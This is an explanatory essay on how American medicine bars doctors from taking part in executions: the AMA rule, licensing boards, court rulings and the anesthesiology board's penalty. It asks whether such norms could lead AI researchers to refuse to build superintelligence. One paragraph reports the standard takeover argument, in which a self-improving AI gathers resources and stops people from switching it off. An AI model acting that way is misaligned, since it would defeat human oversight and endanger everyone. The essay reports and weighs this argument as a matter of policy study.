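# Medical Bans on Taking Part in Executions and Torture as a Model for AI Research

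## Who can punish a doctor, and why is medicine proposed as a model for AI?

Medical bans on executions and torture are rules from doctors' associations that make it unethical for a doctor to take part in either, even where the government permits or requests it. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of doctors in the United States, has condemned participation in executions since 1980. Its current rule, *Capital Punishment*, covers everything from placing a needle to giving technical advice. Most states with the death penalty still expect a doctor to be involved. Alper (2009), in *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions*, reported that the execution statutes of all but two of them provided for some form of participation by doctors. A doctor who helps is therefore doing lawful work that the AMA forbids.

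Some people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, want AI researchers to treat building it much as medicine treats taking part in executions and torture, as work that a decent member of the field refuses even if it is legal. AI researchers have no license that could be revoked, so the comparison depends on which penalties doctors face and who controls them.

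### What each body can take from a doctor

| Body | What it is | What it can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Professional association | A voluntary membership body, such as the AMA | Membership |
| Specialty board | A private board that confirms expertise in one field, such as anesthesiology | Certification |
| Hospital | An institution that decides which doctors may treat patients on its premises | Privileges, meaning permission to work there |
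| State licensing board | A state body with legal power over the profession | The license, and with it the right to practice in that state |
| Court | A judge or jury, after a lawsuit or prosecution | Money or liberty; a court can also block a licensing board's penalty |

Alper points out that expulsion from the AMA doesn't affect a doctor's ability to practice. The same is true of expulsion from the state medical associations, many of which have similar rules. The AMA also can't expel doctors who never joined, and in 2008 about 20 percent of US doctors were members. The share has hardly changed since. AMA (2025) counted 290,796 members at the end of 2024 among 1,553,690 doctors and medical students, which is 19 percent, or 17 percent excluding students from both figures. Membership passed 300,000 in 2025, according to the AMA's *2025 Annual Report*, which would put the share at around a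 fifth. Much of that growth was in cheaper group and sponsored memberships.

The AMA's figures for 2024 imply that nearly half of residents (doctors still in training) are members, compared with about 11 percent of established doctors between 40 and 64. About 16 percent of anesthesiologists, whose skills are the most relevant to lethal injection, belong. A prison looking for an experienced doctor can therefore easily find one who isn't a member and whom the AMA can't punish.

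Certification matters more because many hospitals require it, though no law does, so a specialist who loses it may also lose their job. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology decided to revoke the certificates of anesthesiologists who take part in lethal injections. The board is a private body, so it didn't need a legislature's permission. Hospitals could in principle also withhold privileges from doctors who take part in executions.

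The licensing board can impose the heaviest professional penalty, but it enforces the state's ethics rules, which include the AMA's only if the legislature or the board adopts them. Alper searched the statutes and regulations of all 50 states. Of the 35 that then had the death penalty, only seven referred to the AMA's code, and only Ohio and Kentucky did so by statute. Maryland's regulations let the board consider the AMA's principles but didn't bind it to them. Elsewhere, a board would have to rely on a general clause against unprofessional conduct. Alper doubted that this would work, because doctors are usually present at executions.

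Some legislatures passed safe-harbor laws, which forbid licensing boards to discipline professionals for taking part in executions. Courts in Georgia, California and North Carolina had also ruled against disciplining doctors who carry out state law, and at the time of Alper's survey no board had ever punished a doctor over a lethal injection. Alper thinks boards should generally stay out of the matter, which may have influenced his doubts about their powers, but his count of the statutes does not depend on that opinion.

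At least eight states have tried a different defense and declared by statute that lethal injection is not the practice of medicine. *Lethal Injection and Physicians*, an essay on the clash between state law and medical ethics, argues that doctors who use medical knowledge and skills remain bound by medical ethics, whatever the law calls the act. That may well be right about the doctor's duty, but it doesn't give a licensing board the power to enforce that duty.

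### Norms, stigma and refusal

A written rule is not yet a norm. A norm is a standard of behavior that people in a given role share and expect of one another, and an association can publish a rule that most of the profession ignores. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), divided the life of a norm into three stages:

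- **Emergence:** a few committed people try to persuade others to adopt the norm.
- **Rapid spread:** once enough have adopted it, the norm passes a tipping point, and others follow quickly, partly because they want the approval of those who already have.
- **Acceptance as obvious:** people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

Many norms never reach the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states, with women's suffrage and the laws of war as their main cases, but the stages apply reasonably well to a profession.

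Stigma is the loss of standing among peers for doing work they condemn. It requires no hearing or legal authority, so it can reach people who hold no professional license. But it depends on peers knowing who did the work, and many states have secrecy laws that hide the identities of people who carry out executions.

Conscientious objection is one person's refusal, on moral grounds, to do work that is lawful or ordered. The AMA's text on capital punishment allows it. A doctor with moral objections may decline to help establish whether a prisoner is mentally fit for execution, or to treat a condemned prisoner who is unfit, and may pass the patient to a colleague. The ban on participating in executions, by contrast, applies to all doctors as members of a profession. The AMA lets them hold their own opinions of the death penalty, but forbids even those who support it and would willingly help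 from taking part.

A profession-level sanction is a penalty that members of a field impose on a colleague for the kind of work done, such as loss of license, certification, membership, posts or standing. Penalties from licensing boards count because doctors usually fill most of the seats, even though the boards are state bodies. Prison sentences do not count. When one doctor refuses to take part in an execution as a conscientious objector, the prison can ask another, but the threat of a sanction gives the next doctor something to lose by agreeing.

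### From doctors to AI researchers

The demand that researchers refuse to build superintelligence rests on the fear that it could kill everyone. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sets out the usual argument, in which an AI of roughly human ability improves itself until it far surpasses people. Almost any final goal gives such a system reason to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off. It then pursues its goal in ways people can neither foresee nor stop, and everyone dies as a result. Torres is skeptical of this story but collects estimates from those who take it seriously. The philosopher Toby Ord gives about a one in ten chance that AI with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or something comparably final) within a century. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, puts the chance of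 annihilation above 95 percent. These are personal judgments, and the gap between them shows how little evidence there is to go on. Still, someone who accepts even Ord's figure has an obvious reason to think that building superintelligence is wrong.

Much of the organized opposition to superintelligence wants a legal ban. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for not building, for now, AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), backed by unions, faith groups and AI safety organizations, would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support. The campaign page Stop the Race to Replace Humans reproduces the text in *Say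 No To Reckless AI*. The signatories want a prohibition, which differs from researchers refusing to do the work. For highly autonomous systems, they ask for independent oversight and explicitly rule out "industry self-regulation".

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes licensing engineers and putting them in charge of policing themselves, because Sharma doubts that anyone else can keep AI safe. The paper argues that companies pursue profit over safety, that governments lack the speed and expertise to solve the problem alone, and that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies in court. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, reports a similar proposal by a Fordham law professor for a code that would help developers resist pressure for profit. Sharma's examples of harm mostly involve commercial products, such as biased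 or manipulative systems, so the proposal would have to be extended to cover a refusal to build superintelligence.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller would rely on public stigma instead of institutions. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), he predicted that stigma could deprive the field of talent, money and suppliers. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth.) He argued that AI researchers are used to prestige and have little experience of being hated, and that many could move to well-paid work in gaming or cybersecurity. He took no position then on whether the backlash would be good, but in a later post, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working...*, he writes that people who work on AGI should be "criticized, stigmatized, ostracized, and punished".

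The replies to Miller's plea were mixed. One commenter was willing to call the work evil but usually not the people who do it, because calling people evil makes it harder for them to change course gradually. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller wants to deter, doubted that the tactic would work and said they worked there because they took the risk seriously. One reply proves little about thousands of employees, but it points to a difficulty that medicine shares, since some doctors who attend executions also say they are there to prevent suffering.

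Medicine appeals to these writers because it seems to have gotten its members to follow ethical rules. The clearest example is *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (Siafakas, 2021). Siafakas, a lung specialist at the University of Crete, calls medical ethics the most successful field of practical ethics and proposes an oath for AI scientists because of the danger of superintelligence. Breaking it would carry penalties "such as losing the right to work in AI", though he does not explain who would take that right away. He admits that the medical oath did not stop Nazi doctors or the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, and he also wants an international treaty and regulators with influence over funding. Earlier oaths for scientists were never widely adopted. Siafakas suggests that they came too late, after nuclear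 weapons existed, and that AI scientists have the advantage of an early warning.

The political philosopher Rob Reich contrasts AI with medicine in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022). When a researcher used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos, other scientists shut him out of their meetings and journals would not publish him. Reich says that almost no one can name an AI scientist who was treated the same way because of a model. The Chinese government also imprisoned the CRISPR researcher, so stigma was only part of his punishment. Reich does not think that all of medicine's norms will transfer to AI.

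Others doubt that they will transfer at all. D'Agostino (2022), in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, quotes the computer scientist Daniel Roy, who finds the analogy with medicine "too impoverished" to guide AI research. D'Agostino adds that people who work on AI come from agriculture, finance, the military and many other fields, so they are a less uniform group than doctors. This seems to be a serious problem for any sanction that depends on shared training and a common professional identity. It matters less if the people who could build superintelligence are a small group at a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models.

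The Hippocratic Oath is an odd model for refusing a particular kind of work, because it is a general promise to behave well. A researcher could swear Siafakas's version, which promises to make AI beneficial and safe, and go on building superintelligence with a clear conscience. The execution ban is closer to what the critics of superintelligence want. It forbids all doctors to do one kind of lawful work, even though some capable doctors believe they are right to do it. Whether AI researchers could copy the ban depends on which of the penalties (expulsion, lost certification or stigma, for example) made it effective in medicine, and on whether AI research has an equivalent.

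## How did medicine come to forbid work on executions?

Doctors helped with American executions for decades before any medical association told them not to. *Breach of Trust*, a 1994 report by Human Rights Watch and three partners, describes how two doctors supervised New York's first use of the electric chair in 1890. One told the warden how long to keep the current on. The other ordered it off after 17 seconds, found that the prisoner was still alive, and shouted for the warden's men to turn it back on.

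Lethal injection raised a new difficulty because it looks like medical treatment, and doctors had objected to it long before any state used it. According to Jackson (2006), in *From “Letheon” to Lethal Injection*, an article for California anesthesiologists, a New York committee in the late 19th century proposed injecting prisoners with cyanide but turned to electrocution when the medical profession disapproved. When a British Royal Commission considered lethal injection in the early 1950s, the British Medical Association refused to let doctors carry it out or teach others the technique, rejecting any role for them, and Britain continued to hang prisoners.

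### One willing doctor in Oklahoma

A similar refusal failed in Oklahoma. Bill Wiseman, a state legislator, had voted against his conscience to restore the death penalty and wanted at least to replace the electric chair. In *The invention of lethal injection*, Wiseman (2001) recalls asking for help from his doctor, who was also president of the Oklahoma Medical Association. The association's board answered that no licensed doctor could help devise a method of execution, because a doctor's first duty is to do no harm.

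Jay Chapman, the state's medical examiner, thought this was silly and offered his help. Wiseman warned him that the association considered such work a violation of a doctor's license. Chapman had worried about his career too, according to Fordham Law News' *Meet A. Jay Chapman*, but he went ahead. He dictated a sentence calling for a fast-acting barbiturate to make the prisoner unconscious and a drug to paralyze them. Oklahoma made this law in 1977.

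The medical association had kept out of the work but could not stop Chapman, who then wrote the prison department's protocol and added a third drug, potassium chloride, which stops the heart. Asked why in an interview in Human Rights Watch's *Development of Lethal Injection Protocols*, he replied "Why not?" and said he had done no research. Jackson credits the third drug to advisers in other states, but Chapman's own account is probably the better evidence. The only other doctor known to have advised the legislators was Stanley Deutsch, head of anesthesiology at the state's medical school, who wrote a short letter calling the method extremely humane. Texas passed its own law a day after Oklahoma, and by 2006 prison departments in 36 states used the same three drugs.

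### The ban of 1980 and its gaps

In *Ethics of Medical Participation in Capital Punishment by Intravenous Drug Injection*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 1980, Curran and Casscells argued that doctors should not help with lethal injections. Four states had lethal injection laws by then, though none had used one. Curran and Casscells considered the jobs a doctor might do, from ordering the drugs to pronouncing death. They objected that international principles condemned capital punishment itself and that the Hippocratic Oath defined doctors as healers who never kill or harm their patients. They also thought it improper for doctors to train others to give the injections, and even worse for them to stand by and monitor the prisoner, since the doctor would then decide when the killing could stop. They called lethal injection "a corruption and exploitation of the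 healing profession's role in society", which Human Rights Watch later quoted.

Later that year the AMA's ethics council issued its ban, writing that a doctor "should not be a participant in a legally authorized execution". The council did not define "participant", and it let doctors determine or certify death wherever the law provided for it.

The AMA had a rule two years before the first lethal injection, but that execution showed that the rule left much unsettled. When Texas executed Charles Brooks in December 1982, the prison system's medical director, Ralph Gray, and a second doctor attended to pronounce death. The execution team struggled to find a vein and persuaded Gray to point out the best site, according to Human Rights Watch's *Physician Participation in Executions and Medical Ethics*. Gray later examined Brooks and found him alive, and both doctors suggested allowing more time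 for the drugs to work. Gray could have argued that he was determining death, which the AMA permitted. Choosing the vein was harder to defend, but the rule did not specifically mention it.

In September 1990 three doctors helped to execute Charles Walker in Illinois by placing the intravenous line, monitoring him and pronouncing him dead, although many medical organizations had appealed to the governor to leave doctors out of it. The state legislature responded by hiding the identities of everyone who takes part in executions and allowing the state to pay doctors in cash. In 1991 the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, asked the AMA to define what counted as participating in an execution. The AMA's ethics council did so in 1992, and its definition included determining the moment of death, which the AMA had allowed in 1980.

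*Breach of Trust* followed in March 1994. Its four sponsors read the statutes of all 36 states that had the death penalty, requested the prison rules, surveyed state medical societies and interviewed witnesses. They found that 23 states required a doctor to determine or pronounce death, which conflicted directly with the AMA's new definition. The prison rules often gave doctors a larger role than the statutes did. Oklahoma's law only invited a doctor to attend, but its prison procedures told the doctor to inspect the catheter and make sure fluid would flow into the vein. The sponsors urged states to write the AMA's definition into law and repeal the anonymity clauses, and asked licensing boards to act against doctors who took part.

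### What the AMA forbids and allows now

The current rule, Opinion 9.7.3 of the AMA's code, defines participation as any action that would directly cause the prisoner's death, would help or supervise someone else in causing it, or could automatically set an execution in motion. It then lists examples, and many of the forbidden acts have a permitted counterpart.

| Subject | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
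| Death | Monitoring vital signs, on site or remotely | Certifying death after someone else has declared it |
| Sedatives | Prescribing or giving them as part of the execution procedure | Giving them before the execution to a prisoner who asks for relief from pain or anxiety |
| Attendance | Observing as a doctor | Observing in a completely nonprofessional capacity |
| Mental competence | Determining whether a prisoner is fit for execution | Testifying about diagnoses that bear on the court's decision |
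| Psychiatric treatment | Treating an unfit prisoner to restore competence, unless the state has first commuted the sentence | Relieving extreme suffering from psychosis or another illness |

Doctors may not give technical advice on any method of execution. For lethal injection, they may not choose injection sites, start intravenous lines, prescribe, prepare or give the drugs, test or maintain the equipment, or consult with the execution team.

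How much a doctor contributes to the death does not explain where these lines fall. The AMA allows a doctor to testify at sentencing about medical aspects of aggravating circumstances (facts that favor a death sentence), which could do far more to bring about an execution than reading a heart monitor. But a judge or jury decides the sentence, and the doctor supplies only part of the evidence. Likewise, the AMA says a doctor's opinion on competence should be only one part of what the legal decision-maker considers. The sponsors of *Breach of Trust* had wanted a stricter rule. They considered even a clinical assessment of competence unethical because it helps remove the last legal obstacle to killing the prisoner.

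In 1989 Alabama electrocuted Horace Dunkins. After the first shock, two doctors examined him and found that he was breathing and had a strong heartbeat. One told an official that Dunkins was not dead, both left the room, and the generator started again. When they returned, his heartbeat was weak and soon stopped, and they reported him dead. Neither doctor touched a switch, but their first report led to the second shock. Human Rights Watch and its partners called a finding that the prisoner is still alive "tantamount to an order" to continue.

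If a coroner had declared Dunkins dead, and a doctor had examined the body later and signed the certificate, the doctor could not have influenced the killing, because it would already have been over. This holds only if the doctor does come later, because a doctor who certifies death beside the electric chair and finds a pulse is in the same position as the two in Alabama. Mississippi had the roles backwards. Two local doctors sat behind the gas chamber, watched the heart monitor and told the warden when the prisoner had died, and then a coroner who was not a doctor certified the death.

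### The argument from the healer's role

The AMA argues that doctors should not carry out executions, whether or not the death penalty is wrong. Society lets doctors drug people and cut them open on the understanding that they do it for the patient's good. At an execution, a doctor would use the same skills to harm someone on the state's behalf.

*Breach of Trust* compares executions with war. Many people think some wars are legitimate, yet a doctor who used medical skills to kill enemy soldiers would be acting unethically. An obvious objection is that doctors already work for the state in ways that hurt individuals, for example when their assessment leads to someone losing a disability benefit. *Breach of Trust* answers that killing is uniquely final and that medicine has singled it out for special concern, especially since the crimes of Nazi doctors. This is partly an appeal to tradition,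 but it seems enough to support a narrow rule against killing.

A weaker part of the argument is the prediction that patients will trust doctors less if doctors help with executions. The research for *Breach of Trust* covered laws, medical societies and witnesses, but not patients, so it could not test this. Critics also argue that a doctor might spare the prisoner pain, but the AMA does not accept that as a reason to take part.

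The ban probably could not have succeeded if the argument for it had included opposition to the death penalty itself. Jackson wrote in 2006 that most doctors, like most Americans, favored capital punishment. Those doctors could accept the ban without changing their minds on a political question, because it requires only that they keep their medical skills out of executions. Curran and Casscells had relied partly on principles that condemn executions altogether, but the AMA used only the argument about healers, in keeping with its usual neutrality. Psychiatric News' *AMA Wrong on Capital Punishment* quotes an AMA committee on its "long-standing tradition" of staying neutral on divisive questions that it considers nonmedical.

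Two sponsors of *Breach of Trust*, Human Rights Watch and the National Coalition to Abolish the Death Penalty, opposed all executions. Two others, the American College of Physicians and Physicians for Human Rights, took no position. The Los Angeles Times (1994) called the groups an "unlikely alliance". They agreed at the start that the report would neither support nor oppose capital punishment, and an AMA senior vice-president wrote the foreword. A report that called for abolition could hardly have had the same backers.

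Because the argument is only about healers, it gives other people no reason to refuse to take part in executions. Human Rights Watch reported that when the medical staff of Colorado's prisons refused any involvement in executions, the state used emergency medical technicians to insert the catheter and inject the drugs.

### How the ban spread

Other associations soon followed the AMA. The World Medical Association declared participation unethical in 1981, with an exception for certifying death. The American Nurses Association did the same for nurses in 1983, the American College of Physicians followed in 1984, and the American Public Health Association extended the principle to all health workers in 1985. By 1989, national medical associations in at least 19 countries had formally opposed participation. In December 1994, the American Nurses Association issued a fuller statement, objecting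 that executions imitate care and so distort the purpose of health services.

Prison doctors had the most at stake, since wardens ask them first. Kim Thorburn, a doctor at San Quentin prison in California, refused to take part in executions. In 1982 the prison administration censured her for speaking publicly against the first lethal injection, and she was later passed over for chief medical officer there despite ranking highest on the state's hiring list. The organization for prison doctors eventually adopted a rule that is, on its face, broader than the AMA's. Its 1998 code, which the American College of Correctional Physicians' *Non-Participation in Executions* reaffirms, bars members from involvement in "any aspect" of an execution.

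Anesthesiologists, whose work lethal injection imitates most closely, took much longer. Their national society had adopted the AMA's general principles but not its opinion on executions. In early 2006, a federal judge told California that it could execute Michael Morales either with a barbiturate alone or with medical experts making sure that he was unconscious before the painful drugs reached him. Two anesthesiologists agreed to attend but withdrew when they learned that they might have to intervene. The chair of the AMA's ethics council told American Medical News (2006) that "we're healers, not hangmen" and praised their decision as courageous.

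That summer the president of the anesthesiologists' society advised its 40,000 members to "steer clear" of executions, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *Anesthesiologists Advised to Avoid Executions* (2006). He protested that lethal injection "was not anesthesiology's idea". Chapman was not an anesthesiologist, but the claim overlooks Deutsch's letter. In October the society approved a formal policy. American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Statement on Physician Nonparticipation in Legally Authorized Executions* (2006) declares that capital punishment is not the practice of medicine. Unlike the legislatures that had declared the same, the society concluded that executions should not require a doctor. In 2010 the specialty's certifying board added a penalty for violating the policy.

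Pharmacists took a position later still, although *Breach of Trust* had already found that seven states let them supply execution drugs without a prescription. In 2015, the American Pharmacists Association adopted a policy that discourages its members from taking part in executions but does not forbid it. The American Psychiatric Association adopted the AMA's wording in its *Position Statement on Capital Punishment* (2017).

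The AMA also filed a brief about its rule with the Supreme Court, in *Bucklew v. Precythe*. Russell Bucklew, a prisoner in Missouri, had a rare disease that caused blood-filled tumors, and he argued that lethal injection would make him choke on his own blood. He asked for lethal gas instead. Missouri replied that he had offered no testimony comparing the two methods. His expert, the anesthesiologist Joel Zivot, had refused on ethical grounds to compare them. Henry's *AMA to Supreme Court* explains that the brief supported neither side but agreed with Zivot that helping a court decide which method would hurt less would itself be participation. In April 2019 the Court ruled 5–4 against Bucklew without mentioning the brief, partly because he had not shown that gas would be significantly less painful. A rule meant to keep doctors from harming prisoners may therefore have deprived Bucklew of evidence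 he needed.

In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm reached the stage of rapid spread among professional associations, probably by the mid-1980s, but their support was often weak. In the survey for *Breach of Trust*, only ten of the medical societies in the 36 death-penalty states had a written policy against participation, and another 18 said they would defer to the AMA. Twelve said they would punish a member who took part.

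Individual doctors still did not take the norm for granted. Jackson cites a study in which fewer than 3 percent of AMA members knew the association's position a quarter-century after the ban, and many doctors thought it acceptable to perform some of the forbidden tasks. According to *Physician Participation in Lethal Injection*, Missouri assured the courts in the Bucklew case that a board-certified anesthesiologist would take part in the execution.

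## Has any doctor been disciplined for taking part in an execution?

The AMA has expelled one doctor for taking part in a lethal injection, which appears to be the only penalty the profession has imposed on an American doctor for such work. *Doctors who aid in executions unlikely to face sanctions* (O'Reilly, 2010) reported the expulsion, citing a 2007 article in the AMA's journal. No licensing board had disciplined a doctor over an execution by then, and none is known to have done so since.

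Medical boards have had many opportunities to discipline doctors for taking part in executions. Opponents have filed complaints and lawsuits for more than thirty years, and one board threatened discipline on its own initiative.

| Years | State | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Illinois | Complaint against doctors willing to help execute John Wayne Gacy | The legislature barred the board from acting |
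| 1996–98 | California | Lawsuit by doctors who wanted participants to lose their licenses | The doctors lost |
| 2004–05 | Kentucky | Complaint against the governor, himself a doctor, for signing a death warrant | The board dismissed it |
| 2005–07 | Georgia | Complaint about doctors at the state's executions, then a lawsuit | The board refused to investigate, and the courts let it refuse |
| 2007–09 | North Carolina | Public warning by the licensing board itself | The state supreme court blocked any discipline |
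| 2026 | Tennessee | Complaint over the failed execution of Tony Carruthers | No charge public by late November 2026 |

The Kentucky complaint relied on the broadest reading of the ban. A lawyer, two doctors and a chaplain argued that Governor Ernie Fletcher, a licensed physician, had violated the AMA's rule by signing a death warrant. According to Alper, the board unanimously rejected this because Fletcher had signed as governor, not as a doctor. The argument had some basis, since the AMA's definition of participation includes acts that could automatically set an execution in motion. But accepting it would have made it very hard for a doctor to govern a state with the death penalty.

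### What the boards could enforce

Alper's 2009 study is still the main source on what licensing boards can do about executions. Each board operates independently. Some states' rules have a separate section on medical ethics, while others include ethics under a general definition of unprofessional conduct.

Alper's search of these rules could show what power boards had to discipline doctors, but not whether they had used it. Alper cites a 2006 article for the claim that no board had ever disciplined a doctor over a lethal injection. Its author was Atul Gawande, a Harvard medical professor who had interviewed doctors about their part in executions. So it is slightly inaccurate to say that a survey of 50 states found no discipline.

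The claim is still probably right. The Federation of State Medical Boards published Alper's study in its journal, and its spokesman told O'Reilly that no board was considering a policy to punish participation. A revoked license is also much harder to hide than a dismissed complaint, which a board can easily keep quiet.

The seven death-penalty states that referred to the AMA's code were Kentucky, Maryland, Mississippi, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Ohio and Tennessee. Maryland and New Hampshire have since abolished the death penalty. The number of states with the death penalty has fallen from 35 to 27, according to Sweeney (2026) in *After Failed Execution, Health Workers Say State's Rules Flout Medical Ethics*.

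Some of the seven adopted the code with an exception for state law. Ohio's board may punish violations of the AMA's code only "to the extent permitted by law", and Tennessee's board follows the code only where it doesn't conflict with state law. Ohio law provides for the prison's own doctors to be present at executions, so the statute probably overrides the AMA's rule for a doctor who attends under it.

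O'Reilly lists Kentucky and Illinois as the only death-penalty states that specifically barred doctors from the execution chamber. State law would therefore have supported a Kentucky board that punished a doctor for placing an intravenous line, but the same law made it unlikely that any doctor would take part.

Alper concludes that a board can act only if three conditions hold:

- State law lets the board enforce the AMA's ethics.
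- No safe-harbor law forbids discipline.
- The death-penalty statute doesn't provide for doctors to take part.

He thought few states, if any, met all three. O'Reilly also consulted Deborah Denno, a Fordham University law professor who has written extensively about doctors and executions, and she agreed that boards had a weak case.

Alper had a professional interest in the question as associate director of a death penalty clinic at the University of California, Berkeley. At the time, lawyers for condemned prisoners were arguing that the three-drug method was constitutional only if skilled medical staff made sure the prisoner was unconscious. States replied that medical ethics made such staff unavailable. Evidence that doctors could take part without risking their licenses weakened that reply. Alper's interest is a reason to check his reading of the law, but the rulings he relies on mostly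 support it.

### Three courts side with the state

In 1996 a group of doctors asked a California court to declare that colleagues who took part in executions should lose their licenses. The case, *Thorburn v. Department of Corrections*, apparently takes its name from Kim Thorburn, the doctor who had refused to take part in executions at San Quentin. The Court of Appeal ruled against the group in 1998. The state's penal code appeared to authorize doctors to participate, and the judges thought the legislature would not have allowed this and "simultaneously subjected participating physicians to discipline."

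The court was interpreting what the legislature intended. Because one law permitted a specific act, the judges would not read a more general law on professional conduct as punishing it. That reasoning does not depend on whether the AMA is right about medical ethics.

The Georgia case began in 2005, when Arthur Zitrin, a retired psychiatry professor who opposed the death penalty, asked the state's licensing board to investigate doctors who had taken part in lethal injections. The board refused, and Zitrin and several other doctors sued to make it investigate. They relied on the AMA's ethical opinion, but the trial judge called the AMA "simply a membership organization". He guessed that fewer than half of Georgia's doctors belonged to it and asked whether the plaintiffs really wanted to turn its opinion into Georgia law.

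Zitrin's group lost its case, then lost the appeal in 2007. The appeals court observed that the board's position guaranteed that no Georgia doctor would face disciplinary proceedings for taking part in an execution.

*Zitrin* may not have decided that boards lack the power to discipline doctors for taking part in executions, although Alper counts it as such a ruling. O'Reilly describes the case as dismissed for lack of standing, meaning that the plaintiffs were not the right people to bring it, and Alper himself writes that the trial judge found they had failed to state a valid claim. On either account, the court refused to force a reluctant board to act and didn't have to decide whether a board could discipline doctors if it chose to.

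In January 2007, North Carolina's medical board warned that doctors who facilitate executions could face discipline. State law required a doctor to be present at executions, so the Department of Correction sued, arguing that the board was preventing it from carrying out the law. The AMA filed a brief supporting the board.

In 2009 the North Carolina Supreme Court ruled for the department. The court began by noting that the legislature had written the death-penalty law and had also created the board. It wrote that letting the board punish doctors for "mere participation" would "elevate the created Medical Board over the creator General Assembly". A licensing board can revoke a doctor's license only because the legislature gave it that power, so it cannot use the power to defeat another of the legislature's laws.

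The Georgia and North Carolina rulings together leave critics with few options. Outsiders can't compel a board to act, and Alper considers it clear that courts will not review a board's decision to do nothing. If a board does want to act, the prison department can sue to stop it.

The North Carolina court objected to punishing doctors for "mere" involvement. It might still allow discipline of a doctor who was drunk or who botched a procedure through carelessness, because the legislature presumably did not intend doctors to be incompetent.

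North Carolina later changed the law that had decided the case. InSight+, the news site of the *Medical Journal of Australia*, reported in 2016 that the legislature had passed a Restoring Proper Justice Act in 2015, which dropped the requirement for a doctor to supervise executions. Nurses, physician assistants, paramedics and emergency medical technicians can supervise instead, but a doctor must still certify the death. As of the 2016 report, the state had executed nobody since the board's warning.

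The Act may have weakened the argument against discipline, since a board could now punish a doctor for supervising without making the law impossible to carry out. But if the law still permits doctors to supervise, the California reasoning would protect them, because the court in *Thorburn* found it enough that the legislature had provided for doctors' involvement.

### Laws that protect doctors in advance

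Some legislatures passed laws before a court had settled the matter. These laws are of three kinds, each of which stops a disciplinary case at a different point.

A **safe-harbor law** forbids the medical board to discipline anyone for taking part in an execution. Illinois was among the first states to pass one, in response to the 1994 complaint about the doctors who would help to execute the serial killer John Wayne Gacy. The complaint therefore left the doctors better protected from discipline than before. Other states soon passed similar laws.

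**Laws declaring that lethal injection is not medical practice** remove it from the medical board's authority. Florida's statute, for example, says that preparing and giving a lethal injection is not practicing medicine, nursing or pharmacy. Alper points out that such laws also protect people with no medical license, who might otherwise be penalized for doing work that normally requires one.

A secrecy law can prevent a disciplinary case from starting, because nobody can file a complaint against a doctor whose name they don't know. Illinois's statute also barred anyone from obtaining executioners' identities through legal proceedings and made those identities inadmissible as evidence before any court or board.

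Alper counted at least eight states with laws like Florida's, but that count is now 17 years old, and several states have since abolished the death penalty. He gave no totals for the other kinds of law, writing only that a growing number of states had safe-harbor laws and many had secrecy laws or policies.

Secrecy also limits what anyone can know about which doctors take part in executions and whether they are disciplined for it. Alper thought it very likely that more doctors took part than the public record showed.

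### The anesthesiologists' penalty

Private bodies could still punish their own members after these rulings. On February 15, 2010, less than a year after the North Carolina decision, the American Board of Anesthesiology added the AMA's rule on executions to its certification requirements. The board's *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) explains that taking part in a lethal injection is inconsistent with the professional standing required for certification, and that a doctor who does so may lose the certificate. The rule also covers the field's subspecialties. The board adopted the AMA's definition of participation, so an anesthesiologist could in principle lose certification just for advising a prison on doses.

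Like the AMA, the board took no position on the death penalty itself. It wanted patients never to confuse the death chamber with the operating room, or "the executioner with the anesthesiologist".

Anesthesiologists do much of their work in hospitals, so one who loses certification could also lose a well-paid job and find it hard to get another. Losing certification would matter much less to a doctor who has retired or who works only for a prison that doesn't require it.

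The board doesn't appear to have ever used the rule. Its commentary, written four years after the rule took effect, mentions no doctor who lost a certificate. The threat may have been enough to keep anesthesiologists away, but Missouri's promise of a board-certified anesthesiologist for Bucklew's execution casts doubt on that. If the promise was true, at least one anesthesiologist thought that the fee or the cause was worth the risk, or that the risk was small. Missouri keeps its execution team's identities secret, and the board can't revoke a certificate without knowing who holds it.

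The rule also covers only anesthesiologists, so it doesn't apply to an emergency doctor or a surgeon who places a line for an execution. Rebecca Patchin, then chair of the AMA's board of trustees, told O'Reilly that she hoped other specialty boards and the licensing boards would adopt similar rules.

### A complaint in Tennessee

The failed execution of Tony Carruthers led to the most detailed complaint so far about a doctor's conduct in the execution chamber. Carruthers was sentenced to death for three 1994 murders, which he denies committing. On May 21, 2026, staff at Riverbend prison in Nashville tried to execute him by lethal injection. They quickly placed one intravenous line but could not place the backup line that the state's protocol requires, according to the prison department's statement in *Gov. Lee Grants Temporary Reprieve for Tony Von Carruthers* (Tennessee governor's office,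 2026).

After about half an hour, the physician the state had hired stepped in. The Nashville Banner reported that he asked a staff member to assess the jugular vein and then tried to insert a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart. This is the last resort under Tennessee's protocol. When Maria DeLiberato, a lawyer for Carruthers who was in the room, questioned his qualifications, he answered, "I am qualified." She later said that his hands shook as he repeatedly failed to place the line. Media witnesses on the other side of a door heard Carruthers groan. Governor Bill Lee called off the execution and granted a one-year reprieve.

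The physician had described his experience a year earlier, in a 2025 deposition taken while death row prisoners were suing over the state's protocol. He said he had placed a central line "a dozen or more times", but not since he stopped working in an emergency room in 2013. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the guide wire mistakenly ended up in the patient's carotid artery during one of those procedures. He had an active medical license but confirmed that no hospital had given him privileges.

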